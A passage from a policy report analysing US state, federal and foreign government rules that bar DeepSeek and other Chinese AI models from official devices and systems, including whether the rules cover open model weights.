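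Alabama barred DeepSeek, Manus and "similar harmful technologies" from state IT systems and set out a way to identify others. The governor's memo, quoted in Yellowhammer News' *Governor Ivey orders ban on Chinese-affiliated AI platforms from state IT systems*, cites data collection and Chinese censorship and propaganda as reasons. Agencies can get exceptions for law enforcement and essential government services.

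### Kansas's law and Georgia's bill

Kansas is the only state on StateTech's list that acted by passing a law, HB 2313. Its sponsor, Republican Nick Hoheisel, and two others spoke for the bill at a House committee hearing on February 17. The Kansas Legislature's *HB 2313 Committee Minutes and Testimony* (2025) lists one opponent, NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. The House passed the bill 95 to 27 on March 7, according to Muzzy's *Kansas legislation banning DeepSeek passes to state Senate* (2025). Plural Policy's *HB 2313* (2025) records that the Senate passed its own version on March 20 and Governor Laura Kelly approved it on April 8. The law took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act prohibiting the use of artificial intelligence platforms of concern* (2025).

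The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 2313* (2025) forbids using any device that a state agency owns or issues to access an "artificial intelligence platform of concern". Agencies must also prohibit such platforms on their networks and delete their accounts on them. Law enforcement activities and cybersecurity investigations are exempt.

The law has an unusual definition of a platform of concern. It includes "the artificial intelligence model commonly referred to as DeepSeek" and any model that the company or its successors own or control. Because the law names the model, it probably covers open weights on a state server. It might also cover an unaltered DeepSeek model inside a vendor's product, but it is less likely to cover a heavily retrained version under another name.

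The definition also covers models that a "country of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela) controls directly or indirectly. It would cover a model from Alibaba or Moonshot only if the Chinese government controls that model, which a Kansas agency would struggle to establish.

Georgia's *Senate Bill 104* would have barred any AI system from state equipment if the company that "developed or deployed" it was based in China, organized under Chinese law, or owned or operated by the Chinese state. An agency would only have had to look up where the company was registered and run. The bill does not name DeepSeek, but it would have covered the model weights of both DeepSeek and Alibaba because Chinese companies developed them. It also would have applied to counties, cities and school districts, and it had no exceptions, even for police or security researchers.

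The bill never left committee. LegiList's *SB 104* (2025) gives February 6, 2025, as the date of its latest action.

Georgia restricted DeepSeek anyway, first through the technology authority's memo and then through a standing rule. The Georgia Technology Authority's *SS-22-002 Concerned Goods and Prohibited Software and Services* (2022), as revised on January 29, 2026, lists DeepSeek as a prohibited service and requires agencies to remove it wherever it is already in use. The rule does not apply to the courts, the legislature, the state university system or departments under separately elected officials, all of which the bill would have covered. At least one college at the University of Georgia still applied the state's list to its devices, according to the university's *Updated guidance on usage of prohibited apps and websites*.

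Agencies in Georgia can ask for a one-year exemption. Exemptions for investigations cover only services for creating, viewing or sharing video, so an investigator who wanted to use DeepSeek would have to cite legitimate business use instead.

### The state rules compared

Texas has moved from banning individual apps toward banning all of a company's products. TxDOT's *Prohibited Technologies* (2026), the state transport department's version of the list, includes DeepSeek among developers whose "entire catalogs of products" it prohibits, and also lists DeepSeek's phone app separately. The model weights DeepSeek publishes would ordinarily count as one of its products, so by February 2026 staff could probably no longer run them on the department's machines.

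| Rule | Who is bound | Equipment or networks | What it names | Exceptions | Open weights on a state server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas list | Employees and contractors | State devices, and personal devices used for work | Listed companies and apps | With the state technology department's approval | Unclear in 2025; probably covered at the transport department by 2026 |
| New York ban | Users of state-managed devices and networks | Devices and networks that the state IT office manages | DeepSeek | None announced | Unclear |
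| Virginia order | Agency staff, contractors, anyone on state wireless | State devices and wireless networks | DeepSeek's applications | Certified public safety purposes | Probably not covered |
| Tennessee ban | Users of the state network | State network; the governor also mentioned devices | DeepSeek and Manus | None announced | Probably not covered |
| North Dakota block | State agency staff | State-issued devices | DeepSeek | None announced | Probably not covered |
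| Alabama memo | Executive agencies | State devices and network | DeepSeek, Manus and similar technologies | Law enforcement and essential services | Unclear |
| Kansas law | State agencies and users of their networks | State devices and networks | DeepSeek's models, and models that six countries control | Law enforcement and cybersecurity investigations | Probably covered |
| Georgia SB 104 (not passed) | State and local bodies, including school districts | State equipment | AI from any Chinese company | None | Covered |
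| Georgia standard | Most executive agencies | Systems and devices that the state owns, leases or controls | DeepSeek, in a list of companies and services | One-year exemptions | Unclear |
| Louisiana order | State agencies | Any agency use | All AI | The order requires approval in every case | Needs approval, like any AI |

No rule in the table is known to mention open weights explicitly, although the Energy Department's rule did, according to Ewart and Nomura. The uncertain entries therefore depend on how each state's lawyers interpret words such as "application" and "DeepSeek".

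A few states also restrict purchases. A Texas law, HB 127, bars public colleges from signing or renewing contracts for testing, tutoring or other education software on a published list, and THECB's *Prohibited Software/Applications/Developers* lists DeepSeek. Georgia's governor signed a law on May 9, 2025, that stops agencies from buying goods from certain foreign countries, according to BillSponsor's *Georgia House Bill 113* (2025).

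Idaho had not banned DeepSeek as of August 2025, but it required vendors to certify that the Chinese government does not own or operate them. Dan Ewart, the University of Idaho's chief information officer, said the university had no such certification for DeepSeek, according to The Argonaut's *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus* (2025). This rule would not keep DeepSeek's model out, because an American company that sells a writing assistant built on the model's weights could truthfully sign the certificate.

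### Universities and critics

These rules could have disrupted universities the most, because their researchers study language models and thousands of private phones and laptops use their networks. Universities dealt with the problem through exceptions, and none is known to have objected publicly and received a reply from a state.

New York's ban did not formally apply to the State University of New York (SUNY), but SUNY sent a memo telling its state-operated campuses to follow the ban except in research. Researchers can use DeepSeek with written approval from their campus's head of research, while the campus's security chief makes sure the access does not endanger campus systems. SUNY strongly recommended that community colleges follow the same rules. The University at Buffalo also bars students from opening DeepSeek on university networks, according to *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban* (Zamer,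 2026).

Exceptions are harder to get at the University of Texas at Austin. According to UT Austin's *Texas Block 2.0 Blocking Apps/Services in adherence to Executive Order GA-48*, a request goes through the university's information security office, lawyers and president. It then goes to the Board of Regents for information and to the state technology department for approval.

The same plan contains a rare figure on actual use. Before the university blocked DeepSeek, it found the service in use on 86 of 18,459 managed devices, or about one in 215. Unlike the Department of Agriculture's count, this one includes people who had not yet been blocked. But it covers only one university and excludes the roughly 300,000 devices on campus that the university does not own.

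Jim Coyle of Lookout, a company that sells data security products, criticized the state bans for singling out a few well-known apps. In Government Technology's *Where's DeepSeek Banned?*, he said that millions of apps communicate with servers in China and asked why nobody was "up in arms" about Temu, a Chinese shopping app. He suspected that politics played a part. Texas and Georgia have since added Temu to their lists of banned apps, but they still ban products one company at a time.

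Coyle wanted governments to stop sensitive data from leaving the country, whichever app sends it. Such a rule would have covered Kimi in Texas from the first day. It would also let agencies run DeepSeek's weights on their own servers, which would not satisfy officials in Tennessee or Alabama who object to what the model writes.

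## Which bills in Congress would have barred DeepSeek from government devices?

On February 6, 2025, Representatives Gottheimer and LaHood announced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, before asking governors to ban DeepSeek in March. *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices* (Brown, 2025) compared the bill to the rule that already kept TikTok off federal devices. Other members of Congress later proposed to stop contractors from using DeepSeek and to list AI from rival countries. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had already proposed cutting most ties between American and Chinese AI. None of these bills is known to have passed either chamber.

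### The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act

Gottheimer introduced the House bill, H.R. 1121, on February 7, 2025, with LaHood and 16 other cosponsors. Twelve of the 18 sponsors were Democrats. After researchers reported a link to China Mobile in DeepSeek's code, Gottheimer spoke of a "five-alarm national security fire", according to Northeastern University's *Lawmakers push to ban DeepSeek on government devices*. Senators Jacky Rosen (D-Nevada), Jon Husted (R-Ohio) and Pete Ricketts (R-Nebraska) introduced a companion bill, S. 765, on February 27.

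The U.S. Senate's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) would give the director of the Office of Management and Budget 60 days after enactment to write standards that require agencies to remove DeepSeek from their information technology. The director would have to consult the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Defense, and the heads of the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) differs by only a few words.

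The bill applies to "executive agencies", which in federal purchasing law include the military departments. The same standards would therefore have covered the Pentagon and civilian agencies such as the Department of Agriculture, but not Congress or the courts.

The standards would have to make exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers. Any agency that used an exception would have to document how it was reducing the risk. CAISI's evaluators could probably have continued their work as security researchers. A government chemist who wanted to try R1 in their research would have had a harder time, because the bill has no exception for ordinary science.

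The bill requires agencies to remove the app but doesn't mention reinstalling it or opening DeepSeek's website. The TikTok law of December 2022 had the same gap. The Office of Management and Budget filled it two months later by telling agencies to prevent new installations and block traffic to TikTok, and it would probably have done the same for DeepSeek.

### Does the bill cover open weights?

The bill defines a "covered application" as "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" that High Flyer, or an entity it owns, developed or provides. This clearly includes the phone app. It is less clear whether it includes the website and programming interface, because "successor" may modify "service" as well as "application".

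DeepSeek's open weights, when run on an American server, probably fall outside the definition, as they do under Virginia's order, because the software that runs them usually isn't DeepSeek's and DeepSeek isn't providing a service. A lawyer could argue that the model itself is an application DeepSeek developed, but this stretches the meaning of "application". The argument is weaker still for a vendor's product built on the weights, because the vendor developed and provides the application.

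The sponsors' descriptions of the bill conflict. LaHood said it "will ban the app from federal workers' phones", according to ExecutiveGov's *House Bill Seeks to Ban DeepSeek From Government Devices*. In August 2025, Senator Husted's office (2025) said it would stop DeepSeek from operating on federal devices or networks, which would include a downloaded model. But the office was announcing a letter in which Husted and other lawmakers asked the Commerce Department to check Chinese open models, including R1, for backdoors, so he evidently did not think his bill had dealt with the models.

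The gap probably comes from the TikTok law. The bill follows that law's wording almost line by line, with DeepSeek in place of TikTok and High Flyer in place of ByteDance. The wording suited TikTok because nobody can download its service and run it on a private server.

The substitution also meant that DeepSeek could replace its chatbot with one under a new name and argue that the ban did not apply, because High Flyer was not DeepSeek's official owner.

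### The bill on federal contractors

On May 7, 2025, Rosen and Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced S. 1638, a bill on contractors. Their reason was that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to share the data it collects with the Chinese government, according to *Cassidy, Rosen Introduce Legislation to Protect Sensitive Federal Data from DeepSeek* (Cassidy's office, 2025).

The U.S. Senate's *Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025) would forbid contractors from using DeepSeek for any part of their work on a federal contract. Like NASA's rule, it covers the work regardless of the device used, so it would apply even on a consultant's private phone.

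The contractor bill defines DeepSeek as the device bill does, so a contractor could probably still run DeepSeek's weights on its own server. The bill sets no penalty and, unlike the rules on Huawei, does not require bidders to declare what they use. After consulting the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Commerce could waive the ban in individual cases for research or a national security objective.

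Cassidy and Rosen's bill would also give the Commerce Department a year to report on AI platforms from China and other countries of concern. The report would have to examine where the platforms store Americans' data, whether foreign governments can access it, and how those governments use the platforms for propaganda. It would also have to assess how evading US chip export controls had helped developers build their models.

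### The No Adversarial AI Act

The No Adversarial AI Act would have covered those competitors too. It would apply to AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). Senators Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it as S. 2177 on June 25, 2025. The same day, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, introduced H.R. 4142, the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), with LaHood and two Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Ritchie Torres.

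Under the U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), the Federal Acquisition Security Council would have 60 days to list all AI that a foreign adversary had "produced or developed". The Office of Management and Budget would publish the list within 180 days of enactment, and the council would update it at least every 180 days. A developer could request removal by certifying that its AI did not come from a foreign adversary, and the council would check the claim.

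Agency heads would have 90 days from enactment to "review and consider" excluding and removing the listed AI. They might have to finish their reviews three months before vendors could see the list.

The sponsors presented the act as a ban, but an agency head could "consider" removing a model and then keep it. The act's exceptions suggest that the sponsors meant something stricter, because agencies wouldn't need exceptions if considering removal were enough. An agency head could approve an exception only for research, testing, counterterrorism or counterintelligence, or functions critical to the agency's mission, and would have to notify Congress and the Office of Management and Budget in writing.

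The act's definition of AI is broad enough to include model weights. DeepSeek would count as a "foreign adversary entity" because its headquarters are in China. So would a company based elsewhere if Chinese investors held at least 20 percent of it. But the list covers AI developed by a "foreign adversary", which the act defines as the country, not its companies. Read literally, the act would require the council to show that the Chinese state had developed R1. The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend this, and adding "entity" after "foreign adversary" would fix it.

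The act less clearly covers products that American companies build on DeepSeek's weights. It directs agencies to review AI "provided by" a foreign adversary entity, and an American vendor could argue that it, not DeepSeek, provides the product. The DHS order avoids this problem by expressly covering third-party products.

In August 2025 Krishnamoorthi tried to attach the proposal to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025) calls the proposal a "prohibition on adversarial AI" but keeps the words "review and consider" and adds only that agencies must repeat the review every 180 days. The attempt did not make the proposal law. On October 19, 2026, Moolenaar welcomed the DHS order and said that his bill, "if passed", would extend the ban to all AI models from foreign adversaries, according to the House Select Committee on China's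 *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

### Senator Hawley's bill

Senator Hawley introduced S. 321 on January 29, 2025, two days after DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's chart. The bill would prohibit importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. It would also bar American companies from investing in Chinese AI and from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. The Secretary of Commerce would enforce the rules, with penalties for violations, according to AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*.

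The bill would have affected government devices more than a device ban would, though they were not its subject. If downloading a file from China counts as importing it, no agency, university or hobbyist could have lawfully obtained DeepSeek's weights. The export ban could also have applied to American developers of open models. They can't reliably keep people in China from downloading the weights they publish, so publishing might itself count as an export.

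### Where the bills stood in 2026

| Bill | Who would have to comply | Open weights on a federal server | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (H.R. 1121 and S. 765) | Executive agencies | Probably not covered | In committee in both chambers, mid-2026 |
| Contractor bill (S. 1638) | Contractors working for federal agencies | Probably not covered | Introduced, August 2026 |
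| No Adversarial AI Act (H.R. 4142 and S. 2177) | Executive agencies | Probably covered, but agencies need only consider removal | Not passed, October 2026 |
| Hawley's bill (S. 321) | American companies and individuals | Probably covered, if a download is an import | Introduced, August 2026 |

PolicySoup lists the Senate device bill as still with the homeland security committee (*No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*) and the House version as still with the oversight committee. On August 3, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the other three proposals as "Introduced". Any bill Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

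Neither committee is known to have explained why it did not advance the device bill. Party opposition is an unlikely reason. Most of the House sponsors were Democrats, while the 21 state attorneys general who urged Congress in March 2025 to pass the bill were all Republicans, according to State AG Report's *AGs Urge Congress to Ban DeepSeek AI from Government Devices*. Eleven of their states had their own statewide rules against DeepSeek by the end of 2025.

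The attorneys general made a stronger case against China than against DeepSeek. They cited a Chinese breach of the Treasury Department and the spy balloon that crossed the United States, neither of which involved DeepSeek. They relied on press reports for their claims about DeepSeek's data collection and hidden code. They also pointed out that Congress had already banned TikTok from government devices.

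Congress passed the TikTok ban as part of a large spending bill, and few AI bills pass alone. Steptoe's tracker covers well over a hundred AI bills and lists only one as enacted, a law against publishing sexual images without the subject's consent. The bill to bar DeepSeek from government devices had also become less urgent, since several agencies had restricted DeepSeek on their own, and in December 2025 Congress put DeepSeek provisions for defense and intelligence agencies into larger legislation. These circumstances are enough to explain the bill's delay, but they don't prove what caused it.

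The delay mattered most for civilian agencies. If Congress had passed the device bill on the day the attorneys general wrote their letter, the standards would have been due in early May 2025, more than 14 months before the DHS order.

Congress did advance a different kind of bill in September 2026, one to encourage the use of American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

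### The case against the broader bills

Researchers objected most strongly to Hawley's bill. In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue that the bill could stifle American innovation and weaken the technical lead it is meant to protect.

The objection is persuasive for open models. Hawley's bill could stop an American startup from using a free model even if the startup runs it only on its own servers. It could also discourage American companies from publishing open models, which would make developers elsewhere more dependent on Chinese ones.

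The objection is much weaker against the No Adversarial AI Act, which would still let private companies use any model. The bill would mainly burden vendors that sell the government products built on Chinese model weights. If agencies refused those products, the vendors would have to switch models or maintain a separate version for federal customers.

Hawley argued that the United States should stop sharing its ingenuity with China and subsidizing Chinese innovation. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, made a fuller argument in November 2026, after a seven-month investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. In their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compared these models to Huawei's equipment, which small carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion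 program to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The chairmen argued that models would be harder to trace, because anyone can download, alter and rename them and build them into other products.

The chairmen are right about tracing, which is a reason to act before agencies depend on such products. But the device bill, which Moolenaar cosponsored, would do little about it. The comparison with Huawei is weaker on how long replacement takes. The chairmen wrote that replacing a model can take months, whereas removing the telecommunications equipment took years.

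The report also partly supports the critics. It found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete with Chinese ones at the price and performance companies want, and its first group of recommendations covers building one. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the aim is to spare Americans a choice between "expensive or proprietary U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Until such a model exists, a ban as broad as Hawley's would leave many companies with only the expensive option.

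## What did Congress enact for defense and intelligence agencies in December 2025?

The bill to bar DeepSeek from government devices stayed in committee, but in December 2025 Congress included two narrower measures in the annual defense authorization act. The House passed the act 312 to 112 and the Senate passed it 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. President Trump signed it on December 18, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025).

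Section 1532 requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer and bars contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Section 6604, which covers the intelligence agencies, is much narrower.

### The Pentagon and its contractors

Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to require the "exclusion and removal" of this AI from the department's systems and devices (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, in AGORA's database of AI laws). Exclusion means keeping the AI off the equipment, whether or not anyone pays for it. The device bill did not require this.

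Contractors had the same 30 days, after which they may not use the AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the Pentagon. As in the contractor bill, the ban applies to the work regardless of the device, so a consultant may not use DeepSeek for a Pentagon contract even on a private phone, but may still use it for unrelated work for a private company. For Pentagon employees, Section 1532 covers only the department's own equipment, not their private phones.

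The Secretary can waive either ban case by case, if a waiver is necessary for one of four purposes:

- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities that support national security
- mission-critical functions

A military laboratory testing R1 for hidden weaknesses would fit the second purpose. The fourth could cover almost anything because the section does not define "mission critical". The Secretary must also take whatever steps "the Secretary considers necessary" to reduce the risk.

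The section sets no time limit on waivers and does not require the Secretary to tell Congress about them. Congress set stricter rules for waiving its ban on Chinese telecommunications equipment in nuclear and homeland defense missions. The Secretary may waive that ban only once per case, for one year, and must certify to Congress that the department is removing the equipment, according to the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a memo that changes the Pentagon's contract rules.

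### Which developers the ban covers

The ban applies to "covered artificial intelligence". This means any AI developed by DeepSeek, by High Flyer, or by an entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which High Flyer directly or indirectly holds a stake of at least 20 percent.

Suppose High Flyer holds 15 percent of an AI start-up. That is below the 20 percent line, but the ban still covers the start-up's models if High Flyer funds it. If High Flyer bought its shares from the start-up, it has funded it. If it bought them from one of the founders, the start-up received nothing, and the ban would cover its models only if High Flyer helped in some other way, such as by lending it chips. The section does not define funding or support and sets no minimum, so on a literal reading even a small grant would count.

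Contractors may find this hard to check, because a company's share register might show a 20 percent stake but would not show a loan of computing time.

The section names DeepSeek separately, so it covers the company even though DeepSeek's official owner is Liang's partnership, not High Flyer. The definition also covers what High Flyer backs but not DeepSeek's other backers, so Tencent's 2026 investment in DeepSeek did not bring Tencent's own models under the ban. A new laboratory that Liang funded personally, with no help from High Flyer or DeepSeek, would probably not be covered either.

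### A common misreading

Several law firms' summaries describe a much broader ban. WilmerHale's client note *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) states that Section 1532 prohibits the Pentagon from using AI from North Korea, China, Russia and Iran, "including DeepSeek and HighFlyer AI systems". Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) gives a single definition of "Covered AI" that includes every company based in those four countries. Bradley repeated the error in the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (May 2026) and warned contractors that looking for DeepSeek's name was not enough.

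The mistake is easy to make, because the section uses two nearly identical terms. "Covered artificial intelligence" is the AI of DeepSeek, High Flyer and the companies High Flyer backs. A "covered artificial intelligence company" is something much broader. It is any provider of AI models or applications that meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
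- It is subject to unmitigated ownership, control or influence by one of those countries, as determined by the Secretary.
- It is on the Consolidated Screening List, which the Commerce Department maintains, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

The mandatory ban applies only to AI covered by the first term. For AI from the broader group of companies, the Secretary "shall consider issuing" guidance to exclude and remove it, but only if the Secretary determines that there is a risk to national security. The Secretary can therefore comply by considering guidance without issuing any. The No Adversarial AI Act has the same weakness.

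The rules for contractors confirm this reading. One paragraph bars them from using covered AI without any further step. A separate paragraph bars them from using the other companies' AI only "if the Secretary of Defense issues guidance". Congress would not have needed the second paragraph if the first covered every Chinese developer.

Section 1532 prohibits an engineer from using DeepSeek's R1 to draft a report for the Pentagon unless the Secretary has granted a waiver. It prohibits using an Alibaba model for the same work only if the Secretary has issued guidance against that model.

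Bradley also wrote that the ban applies to contracts with the intelligence community, but the text mentions only contracts with the Department of Defense. The department includes the National Security Agency and several other intelligence agencies, but not the CIA.

The lawyers' caution makes some practical sense because the Secretary could issue guidance at any time, and the section gives contractors no grace period after that. Freshfields also expects the Pentagon to make companies certify that they comply. A false certification could expose them to a suit under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money. A contractor may reasonably decide to avoid all Chinese models, but doing so would be a precaution.

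The error could do more harm in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), written for members and their staff, also describes a prohibition on systems from all four countries. A member who relies on it could conclude that the Pentagon already has to remove Alibaba's models and see no need for another law.

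### The intelligence agencies

U.S. Congress (2025) titled Section 6604 "Prohibition on use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems". But the section's text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, only required the Director of National Intelligence to write standards within 60 days, by February 16, 2026. Those standards must require intelligence agencies to remove "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". The section sets no deadline for agencies to finish the removal.

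The standards also cover only national security systems, including those that contractors run for the agencies. These systems handle classified information or serve purposes such as intelligence work, code-making and the command of troops. An ordinary payroll system usually falls outside the definition. The Director must include exceptions for national security purposes and for research, along with rules to reduce the risk when an agency uses an exception. Unlike the Pentagon's waivers, these exceptions do not require the head of the department to decide each case.

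### Open weights under the two sections

Section 1532 covers "any artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed, and it uses a broad definition of AI from earlier laws. It therefore covers a copy of R1 on a Pentagon server, even if the server has no internet connection and another company wrote the software that runs the model. The Pentagon's network block of January 2025 did not affect such copies. Section 1532 also forbids staff to use DeepSeek's models through a platform such as Ask Sage, unless the Secretary grants a waiver.

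Section 6604 covers an "application", which, as in the device bill, clearly includes the phone app but probably not downloaded weights. The section's title refers simply to DeepSeek, which suggests broader coverage. The Director could choose to write broader standards, but the text doesn't require them.

The two sections lead to different results in several common cases.

| Case | Section 1532, on the Pentagon's systems | Section 6604, on intelligence agencies' national security systems |
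|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | Covered | Covered |
| DeepSeek's open weights on a disconnected server | Covered | Probably not covered |
| A vendor's product that runs an unaltered DeepSeek model | Covered | Probably not covered |
| A model from a start-up that High Flyer funds | Covered | Not covered |
| A model from Alibaba | Covered only if the Secretary issues guidance | Not covered |

Section 1532 is hardest to apply to a DeepSeek model that an American company has heavily retrained. Both companies helped make the model, and the section does not specify how much DeepSeek must have contributed for it to count as AI "developed by" DeepSeek. The term "successor artificial intelligence" does not resolve this, because it covers only successors that DeepSeek or a company tied to High Flyer developed.

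Section 1532 also covers the equipment of the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies in the Defense Department, so the gap in Section 6604 matters more for the CIA and the intelligence offices of civilian departments such as State and Treasury.

It is not clear whether Congress intended the difference. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, which the House and Senate committees negotiated, does not discuss DeepSeek, but it urges agencies to examine the weights and training data of any AI system they are considering. An agency that followed this advice would examine a DeepSeek model before adopting it but would not have to reject it.

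### What happened after the deadlines

Both deadlines passed without any known public announcement. The Pentagon is not known to have published guidance under Section 1532 on DeepSeek or other Chinese developers, and the Director of National Intelligence is not known to have published the standards.

This is weak evidence that they did nothing, because neither section requires them to publish their measures or report to Congress. Other parts of the act have the same problem. A Pentagon committee on advanced AI was due by April 1, 2026, but as of June 30, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, had found no public material showing whether it existed. They suggest that Congress include more briefing requirements in future AI provisions. Similar requirements would help show how these two sections are being carried out.

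The Pentagon can also order a removal without announcing it. On March 6, 2026, during a dispute with the American AI company Anthropic over how the military could use its models, the department's chief information officer signed a memo giving commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The public learned of the memo because a copy reached reporters, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A similar memo on DeepSeek may exist.

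Contract rules are easier to check because contractors have to be able to read them. On June 29, 2026, the Department of Defense revised its rules on supply chain security. The covering memo lists the laws that the revision carries out, including two on Chinese military companies but not Section 1532. In a further revision in July, the Department of Defense told contracting officers not to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company under those rules. That exemption does not affect Section 1532, so the Secretary could still issue guidance against Alibaba's AI because the company is based in China.

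The ban binds contractors even without a contract clause, since Congress addressed it to them directly. But a clause would settle practical questions the section leaves open, such as what a company must check and whether it must declare the AI it uses, as bidders must do for Huawei's equipment. It could also settle whether the ban covers subcontractors. Bradley's article says the duty extends to subcontractors and suppliers at every tier, but the section mentions only a contractor working "under a contract with the Department of Defense".

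On March 6, 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a much stricter clause for its own contracts. It would require contractors to disclose every AI system they use in their work and to use only "American AI systems", according to Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI*. This would rule out DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and European models. The draft does not implement Section 1532, but it would affect companies that sell to any agency through GSA contracts.

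### Proposals for fiscal 2027

The next defense bill is not known to change Section 1532. MeriTalk reported that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version 44 to 12 on June 4, 2026. The Senate committee reported its own on June 15. Basumallik and colleagues reviewed the AI provisions in both versions that July and described proposals on autonomous weapons, AI incidents and competition among vendors, but none on DeepSeek. Both chambers still had to agree on a final text, which could include changes to Section 1532.

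The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would extend Section 6604's removal duty to any product or service from a Chinese entity on one of three US government lists, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The lists are the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, a list of companies in China's military-industrial complex, and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The bill would also require a security assessment before intelligence agencies buy certain technology made in China or anything from a company connected to the Chinese government. Senator Cotton, who had asked the White House budget office for a government-wide ban in February 2025, brought the bill out of committee in May 2026.

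The phrase "any product or service" is broad enough to include open weights, but it applies only to listed companies. Unless DeepSeek is on one of the lists, the amended section could require agencies to remove a listed rival's downloaded model while still covering DeepSeek's "application" but not its downloaded models.

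## Which foreign governments barred DeepSeek from official use?

Other governments restricted DeepSeek about as quickly as American agencies did, and some wrote clearer rules. By the time Congress legislated for the Pentagon in December 2025, Taiwan, Australia, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Belgium had told public servants to stop using it, and several South Korean ministries had blocked it. Italy, which news reports often add to this list, limited the public's access through a privacy order that set no rule for officials.

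Australia and the Czech Republic published the most detailed rules. Both banned DeepSeek's hosted service but let agencies run its open weights on their own computers under certain conditions.

### Taiwan

On January 31, 2025, the day of NASA's memo and the Texas ban, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs issued a "special warning advising" government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to restrict DeepSeek, although it titled the announcement *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*. Premier Cho Jung-tai announced a prohibition for all government agencies on February 3, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

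The ministry relied on principles that Taiwan's cabinet issued in 2019, which require public bodies to restrict products that endanger national cybersecurity. The ministry put DeepSeek in that category because it is "a Chinese product" and might send data abroad or leak it. The principles cover ministries, local governments, public schools and state-owned enterprises. Regulators must also make sure that critical infrastructure providers and government-funded foundations comply.

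Lee Yen-hsiu, a legislator from the opposition Kuomintang, objected that such broad restrictions could harm academic research and students' learning. She also criticized the ministry for explaining too little. The ministry had given no details of enforcement.

The cabinet partly met her objection by letting public universities and research institutions use DeepSeek with approval. Wu Cheng-wen, the minister in charge of science policy, said they should download the model to computers that hold no personal data. Running a downloaded model can already keep users' text from going to China, so the extra precaution makes more sense if officials were still unsure how the model, or the software running it, would behave.

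A week later, on February 10, Taiwan's digital ministry kept the ban but asked the National Institute of Cyber Security to test DeepSeek for vulnerabilities and misinformation, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan continues ban on DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025). A deputy minister said the evaluation was meant to ensure that data did not go back to DeepSeek's servers.

### Australia's mandatory direction

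On February 4, 2025, Stephanie Foster, the top official at Australia's Department of Home Affairs, ordered DeepSeek off federal government systems. She issued the order under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), a set of security rules for federal bodies. The head of each body must follow any direction issued under the framework, according to the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*.

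The direction requires federal bodies to prevent the "access, use or installation" of DeepSeek's products, applications and web services, and to remove any they find. It combines a device ban, a network block and a removal duty. Most American agencies adopted these measures separately or not at all. The direction binds departments and most agencies, but not government-owned corporations such as Australia Post and the broadband company NBN Co. Federal employees may still use DeepSeek on personal devices that aren't connected to government networks, according to Information Age's *DeepSeek ban extended to federal govt devices*.

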